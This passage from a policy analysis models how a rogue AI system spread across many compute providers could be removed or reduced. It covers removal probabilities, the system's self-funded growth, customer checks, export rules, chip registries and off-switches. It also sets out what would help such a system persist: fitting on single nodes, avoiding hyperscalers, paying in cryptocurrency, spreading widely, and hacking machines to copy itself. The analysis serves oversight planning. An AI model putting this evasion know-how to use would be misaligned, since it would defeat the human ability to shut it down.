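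Greenblatt has the better argument about small systems. At the end of 2025, the compute outside the hyperscalers was equivalent to about 725,000 eight-H100 servers. Not all of those chips are for rent, but a rule covering every eight-GPU rental would affect a very large number of ordinary customers. A system that needs only one server also has many chances to find a seller who doesn't vet customers closely.

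Ngo's argument is stronger for large systems. A system with 10,000 H100s would have to move more than $250 million a year through banks, exchanges or providers' accounts. It could split the spending among many small rentals, but it would then have to keep hundreds of accounts open, and investigators could learn something from each one they found.

The size of the model also matters. Greenblatt guessed that a leading model's weights might take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, in which case one copy would need 8 to 12 eight-GPU servers. Wijk calculated whether ordinary data-centre connections could link that many machines:

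- He imagined a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each and split across 20 servers.
- Each token requires one server to send the next about 32 kilobytes, so a connection of one gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second.
- Allowing for inefficiency, he halved this to 15,000, at which rate the servers would use 20 to 25 percent of their computing power.

Wijk considered this borderline but probably workable. A system that needs 20 connected servers per copy has fewer possible hosts than one that fits on a single node, and its orders are more likely to attract attention. Open-weight models that fit on one node are therefore the hardest to cut off by blocking payments.

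The participants disagreed less than it might seem. Ngo was mainly asking whether a rogue system could become large enough to matter, while Greenblatt and Wijk were asking whether anyone could get rid of it altogether. Simple arithmetic shows why these two questions can have different answers.

### Removing every copy and reducing the scale

The following model is an illustration with invented success rates. Suppose a rogue system has copies at *n* providers, and each provider independently has probability *q* of removing the copies it hosts. The chance that every provider succeeds is *q*ⁿ. The table assumes that *q* is 95 percent and that each provider hosts the same amount of the system.

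| Providers hosting copies | Chance that all succeed | Average number that fail | Average cut in scale | Success rate each would need for a 90% chance of complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 0.15 | 95% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 | 95% | 99.8% |

Here *n* counts only the providers that host copies. If the system uses three of a market's 200 providers, the chance of complete removal is still 86 percent. A fragmented market makes removal harder because it gives the system more places to spread to, or to move to after losing an account.

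A second attempt can help a lot. If every provider that failed tried again with the same chance of success, each would have a 99.75 percent chance of succeeding by the end, and there would be an 88 percent chance that all 50 would. Trying again works if the first attempt failed by accident, for example because a technician overlooked a machine, but not if the provider refuses to act or can't tell which customer to cut off.

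Real providers also differ in size and willingness to cooperate. Suppose a system's copies are spread in proportion to the world's AI compute, so that hyperscalers host 71 percent of the system. If the hyperscalers remove every copy they host and the other owners remove theirs half the time, 14.5 percent of the system remains on average (0.29 × 0.5). A system that started with 10,000 H100s would keep 1,450 of them, or about 181 eight-GPU nodes. Each node could hold a copy of Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per parameter, so about 181 copies could keep running.

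The result depends heavily on where the copies are. A system that avoided the hyperscalers would keep half of its capacity, even with the largest companies cooperating fully.

Suppose that either 5 or 500 owners hold equal shares of the 29 percent, and that each has a 50 percent chance of removing the system from its share. In both cases, 14.5 percent of the system remains on average. But the chance that nothing remains is about 3 percent with 5 owners (0.5⁵) and practically zero with 500. Each removal reduces the system's scale whatever the other owners do, but complete removal requires every owner to succeed.

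Having more owners makes the reduction in scale more predictable. If one owner held the whole 29 percent, the system would keep either all of that capacity or none of it. With 500 equal owners, it would almost always keep between 13 and 16 percent.

Barnett argues that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. But a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine an attempt to restrain AI, even if they remain a small share of the total.

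### When providers succeed or fail together

The formula *q*ⁿ assumes that providers succeed or fail independently, but their decisions are often linked because they share suppliers, information and governments.

Some of these links make complete removal easier. If 50 brands rent out machines that belong to ten owners, those owners can switch the machines off. If each owner has a 95 percent chance of removing the system, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for 50 separate providers. A rental marketplace can likewise count as one provider, however many owners list machines on it.

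A shared order can help even more. Suppose a government order has a 50 percent chance of making all 50 providers find and remove their copies, and that they act independently if it doesn't. The chance of complete removal is then about 54 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08). An order that reaches only 45 of the 50 helps much less, because the other five still have to succeed on their own. Even if it worked perfectly on the 45, all 50 would succeed only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

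The same links can make providers fail together. If they all rely on one blacklist, they will all miss a customer who isn't on it. In the extreme case, 50 providers that always succeed or fail as a group would remove every copy 95 percent of the time and none 5 percent of the time. Independent providers rarely remove every copy, but they almost never leave the system at full size. Someone mainly concerned about the harm a large system could do in the next week might reasonably prefer independent providers, while someone who fears that any surviving copy could start the problem again would prefer coordination.

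### Removing copies faster than they return

The calculations so far assume that the system adds no new copies. If surviving copies can pay for compute to run more, people have to remove copies faster than the system adds them.

Suppose that each month people remove a share *r* of the system, and the remainder then grows by a share *g*. After one month, the system's size is

original size × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)

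The system shrinks only if *r*, the share of it that people remove each month, is greater than *g* ÷ (1 + *g*), where *g* is its monthly growth rate without removals. If it would otherwise double every month, people have to remove more than half of it each month. If it would grow by 16 percent, they have to remove more than about 14 percent.

If the system reinvests everything it earns and can always find machines, *g* depends on a copy's earnings relative to its running cost. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU node costs about $17,200 a month. A copy that earns $20,000 a month has $2,800 left, which pays for about 16 percent of another node. A copy that earns $34,400 can pay for a second node, so the system doubles each month.

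This greatly affects how long a cut in scale lasts. The table shows how long the system would take to recover if people removed nothing more after the initial cut.

| Starting point | Growth of 16% a month | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% of the original system, growing back to full size | about 13 months | about 3 months |
| One node, growing to 1,250 nodes | about 4 years | about 10 months |

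A rogue system might not earn enough to grow. Segerie asked in 2024 whether an AI could earn $1 an hour for each GPU it rented, but by late 2026 it would have needed almost three times as much. He also expected the number of copies to level off eventually. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that ordinary companies would use the same kinds of AI to do the same work. This competition would lower the price of AI services or raise the price of compute until the work paid only enough to cover the compute, and a rogue system would have no money left for more copies. The argument is good for legal work over the long run, but it applies less well to crime, which law-abiding companies stay out of, and it may not hold over the next few months.

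A shortage of GPUs would also limit growth, until a slump in demand made them easier to rent. Even a system with plenty of money could not have expanded quickly in spring 2026, when SemiAnalysis struggled to find just 64 GPUs for its clients.

Restrictions on payment can therefore be useful even if they are far from perfect. In the example above, growth falls from 16 percent to zero if they raise a copy's costs by $2,800 a month. Copies on prepaid services also stop when the money runs out, so people don't have to find every copy. However, stored weights can remain after that, and somebody could load them again later.

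Payment controls also can't stop a system from using machines it doesn't pay for. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study of AI agents that break into computers and copy themselves, warns that a spreading population of agents would have no single off switch, much like the peer-to-peer training networks that Kryś and colleagues describe. The owner of each compromised machine would have to find and remove the intruder, and many of those owners might never have rented out a GPU. The study adds that an AI acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that people deployed deliberately.

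## Which controls still reach scattered providers?

To remove a rogue AI system's last copies, many small providers would have to act, or someone would need influence over all of them. Governments can make providers check their customers, providers can warn each other, and the companies that supply providers with payment services, buildings, networks and chips can pressure them. These controls work much better against a system that needs thousands of GPUs than against one that needs eight.

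### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check can stop an unwanted customer before any work starts. A thorough check also covers who owns the customer's company and what the hardware is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed controls and describes such checks as technically simple for one provider but hard to coordinate across several.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. They would have had to verify their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The department had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for part of it. The customer checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so the revocation did not formally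 end the proposal. Its official status since then is unclear, but it is not binding until the department finalises it.

Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have left gaps. An American marketplace would probably have had to check its foreign renters, but a Korean neocloud renting out its own machines would not. On a blockchain compute network, the rule might have covered an American company that owned machines or ran a website for customers, but it could hardly have covered the network itself, which has no company to keep the records.

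The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it is not a close equivalent. Ansari points out that it relies on the developers' own figures. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing. This general internet rule doesn't depend on how many AI chips somebody rents.

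### Export rules for rented chips

The US is introducing new customer checks through export law instead. US rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a rule against this practice. It took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

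A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes.

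Several features of the rule suit a scattered market:

- It counts linked data centres together, so splitting a workload between them doesn't avoid the limit.
- It covers access through intermediaries, which would include resellers and marketplaces.
- It can apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers.

BIS also expects chip sellers to find out and record how a foreign data centre verifies its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping. A neocloud that rents out spare machines on Akash could struggle to provide this information, because it may know a tenant only as a blockchain address.

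But the rule wouldn't stop most rogue AI systems. It doesn't apply to a customer with a front company in Ohio, or to anyone using a few dozen nodes. It would help with termination mainly by providing records that investigators could use to trace a customer.

The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the agency now maintains that the restriction has applied since 2023.

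That bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, is before the US Congress. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

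The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' remote use of items under US export jurisdiction when the department finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Because the bill regulates access to the chip, whatever kind of company provides it, it could cover marketplaces, resellers, foreign neoclouds with American chips and machine owners on a blockchain network. But it doesn't require providers to identify their customers, and little would change until the department wrote regulations. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites JPMorgan's view that enforcement could involve requiring Asian cloud providers to verify their customers and obtain licences.

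Congress may act sooner through its annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach another measure to the bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

Commerce also requires recipients of the chips it allows into China to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, under licence terms that the Federal Register (2026) published in January.

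### Warnings between providers

A provider that closes a suspicious account has information that other providers need. Suppose that a rogue AI system applies to 20 providers, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of recognising it. There is almost no chance that all 20 will refuse it on their own. If they share warnings and act on them, only one has to recognise it, and the chance that at least one will is about 99 percent (1 − 0.8²⁰).

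Sharing would also help providers detect split training runs. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, a research organisation, that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. Ansari also describes a proposal for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. If providers combined their counts, they could notice a customer who stayed below the threshold at each of them but exceeded it in total.

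Providers could share a warning within minutes, but they would first need a legal basis for exchanging customer data. They would also need a reliable way to match accounts, because a blacklisted customer could apply elsewhere under another name. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with split training runs.

Automatic monitoring could supply some of the warnings. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. The customers involved weren't trying to hide their training, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are. It also wouldn't distinguish a rogue AI system that is only running a model from the many legitimate customers who do the same.

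### Payments, buildings, networks and staff

Platform operators can act fastest. A marketplace can close a renter's account, which cuts the renter off from every owner's machines, and Console's operator can shut out most of Akash's customers.

Payment companies could presumably block a known card or bank account within hours, but they would have more trouble finding the right one unless the operation is large. Rahman estimates that training a model on the scale of Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B across many small sites would take about $441 million of hardware, and argues that financial investigators could easily detect a private buyer spending that much. Payment companies have less influence over customers who pay in cryptocurrency.

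A data-centre landlord can cut the power in minutes, but this usually affects every customer on the machines. Landlords also know how much electricity a tenant uses, but that reveals little about a small system. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, an eight-GPU node uses about 283 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly 13 times as much. Even that would be hard to distinguish from weather simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

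Network carriers can disconnect a site once somebody gives them its address. Finding the site themselves is much harder because most traffic is encrypted. Rahman calculates that low-communication training could use less than 40 megabits a second per site, while the average American home can download at 310. A model that only answers questions can use even less bandwidth than training. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as having very low effectiveness.

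Staff can notice things that records don't show. Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers, because a developer that trains a model across hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rewards require no new hardware, but they would help less against a rogue AI system that rents a few servers online, because the people who work on those servers may not know what is running on them.

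### Registering chips and locating them

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. It could help identify the owners of the 3.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI can't assign to a named owner. Chip makers and governments would have to build it together, and owners would have to report every sale. Building it could take years, but looking up an owner afterwards would take minutes. New chips would be relatively easy to register because, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Chips already in use would be harder, especially smuggled ones.

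Any registry also needs a minimum cluster size. One proposed treaty would require registration of clusters with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Rahman would add a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, because some older chips are slow but can hold large models. A single node of eight H100s has half that much memory and would not have to be registered. Exempting nodes of this size spares universities and small businesses the paperwork, but one such node can run a copy of Mistral Large 4.

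Location checks could keep a registry accurate after chips leave the factory. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

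Nvidia has started to require location tracking. Eastland reports that Nvidia will make neocloud customers outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, partners that want to keep their official status must take part. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's next chips has a strong reason to agree, even if its own government doesn't require tracking.

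But Nvidia's influence is limited. JPMorgan calculates that its share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen from more than 80 percent in 2023–2025 to 39 percent. And the requirement targets neoclouds, so it probably won't apply to someone who lists a gaming PC on Vast.ai.

The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have also agreed to attach to the defence bill, would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If every chip sold from 2027 onwards had a tracker and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold earlier would make up only about 15 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028. That would still be more than 50 million H100-equivalents. A tracker shows which building a chip is in, but not who is renting it or what it is running.

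More forceful controls need new chip designs. Ansari sorts the proposals into four levels of readiness, and the table lists those most relevant to scattered providers.

| Readiness | Controls |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Closing cloud accounts, billing records, inspections, rough power monitoring |
| Near term | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Needs research and development | Chips that count their own operations, hardware off-switches, tamper-resistant location checks |
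| Speculative | Chips that limit their own links to other chips, training runs that need several parties' approval |

In one off-switch design, a chip needs a new licence at regular intervals and drops to 1 percent of its normal performance if the licence expires. The authority that issues licences could then stop a machine without its owner's help, though every customer on the machine would lose access. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

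Someone who physically has a chip might also disable the control. The security features in today's H100s protect cloud customers' data but were not designed to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari argues that even a government couldn't economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Someone who needs only eight chips would have much less work to do.

### Is AI compute just ordinary computing?

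Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this whole approach starts from a mistake. His *It's just distributed computing* argues that "artificial intelligence" is a name for many applications of machine learning rather than a single technology, and that they all run on a worldwide system of distributed computing. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes that system as a combination of devices, networks, data and software. Mueller says large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same concerns then.

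If so, governing AI can't be clearly separated from governing computing in general. A government that tried to control AI through compute would have to control all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. In a conference summary of *Rethinking AI Governance*, he adds that many proposals are infeasible or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, and could backfire on their supporters.

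This objection is much weaker for large systems, because a government can restrict a large training run or service without controlling every computer. Export officials already distinguish advanced AI chips from ordinary processors by their performance, and most computers lack the memory and fast links that a large model needs. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and only around a dozen companies have enough to train a leading model. Low-communication training doesn't remove these companies' advantage because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, it changes how developers use compute without reducing how much they need.

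Mueller's objection is much stronger when the aim is to remove every copy. A server running a rogue copy could be identical to one running a hospital's chatbot. To find them all, a government would need to know what was running on every eight-GPU server and, as capable models get smaller, on ordinary gaming PCs too. That would be close to the total control Mueller describes. Ansari, who calls Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature, accepts that even frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

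### What the controls would cost

Customer checks and workload monitoring give providers, and potentially governments, information about what customers do with rented computers. Sharing that information makes mistakes more damaging. If each of 20 providers had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest customer, a shared blacklist would include that customer about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A fair system would need an appeals process, which would also let a rogue AI system's operator argue for reinstatement.

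The checks would take up a larger share of small providers' income. The average Akash lease brought in less than $6 in early 2026, so a check costing a few dollars could use up most of the revenue from a new customer's first job. A ten-person neocloud may also struggle to apply the 132-page November export rule, while a hyperscaler has lawyers to handle it. Crowell & Moring expects the Remote Access Security Act to disrupt compliance work even at established cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly 20 years that renting out computing power isn't an export.

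If these costs drove small providers out of business, termination would become easier, but customers would have less choice and the largest companies would gain power. Kryś and colleagues list protection against such concentration among the benefits of decentralised AI, as well as training on private data without handing it to a central company. Location tracking and remote off-switches would also give the United States, where most of the chips are designed, a great deal of power over other countries' computers. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share control of an off-switch.

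### Controls by type of supplier

The table assumes that someone has already identified the account, company or machine to act against, except in the rows on customer checks and shared warnings. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Control | Speed | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | Rental marketplaces | Blockchain compute networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Minutes to days per customer, after rules exist | Strong | Strong where required | Partial: depends on the platform | Weak outside the main websites |
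| Shared warnings | Minutes, after a system exists | Strong | Partial: members only | Partial: the platform must join | Weak: new addresses are free |
| Account closure by the operator | Immediate | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial: users with their own tokens can avoid it |
| Payment blocks | Hours to days | Strong | Strong | Partial: some take cryptocurrency | Weak for users with their own tokens |
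| Landlords and carriers | Minutes, but affects other customers | Partial: they own many of their sites | Partial | Partial: one site at a time | Partial: one site at a time |
| November 2026 export rule | In force, but licensing is slow | Partial: large customers from restricted countries | Partial: same limit | Weak: few rentals are large enough | Weak: same problem, and owners may not know the tenant |
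| Chip registry | Years to build, minutes to consult | Strong | Strong for declared chips | Weak for small owners | Weak for small owners |
| Location checks in software | Seconds, after installation | Strong on supported chips | Strong on supported chips | Weak for gaming cards | Weak for gaming cards |
| Hardware off-switches | Five and a half to eight years to become widespread | New chips only | New chips only | New data-centre chips only | New data-centre chips only |
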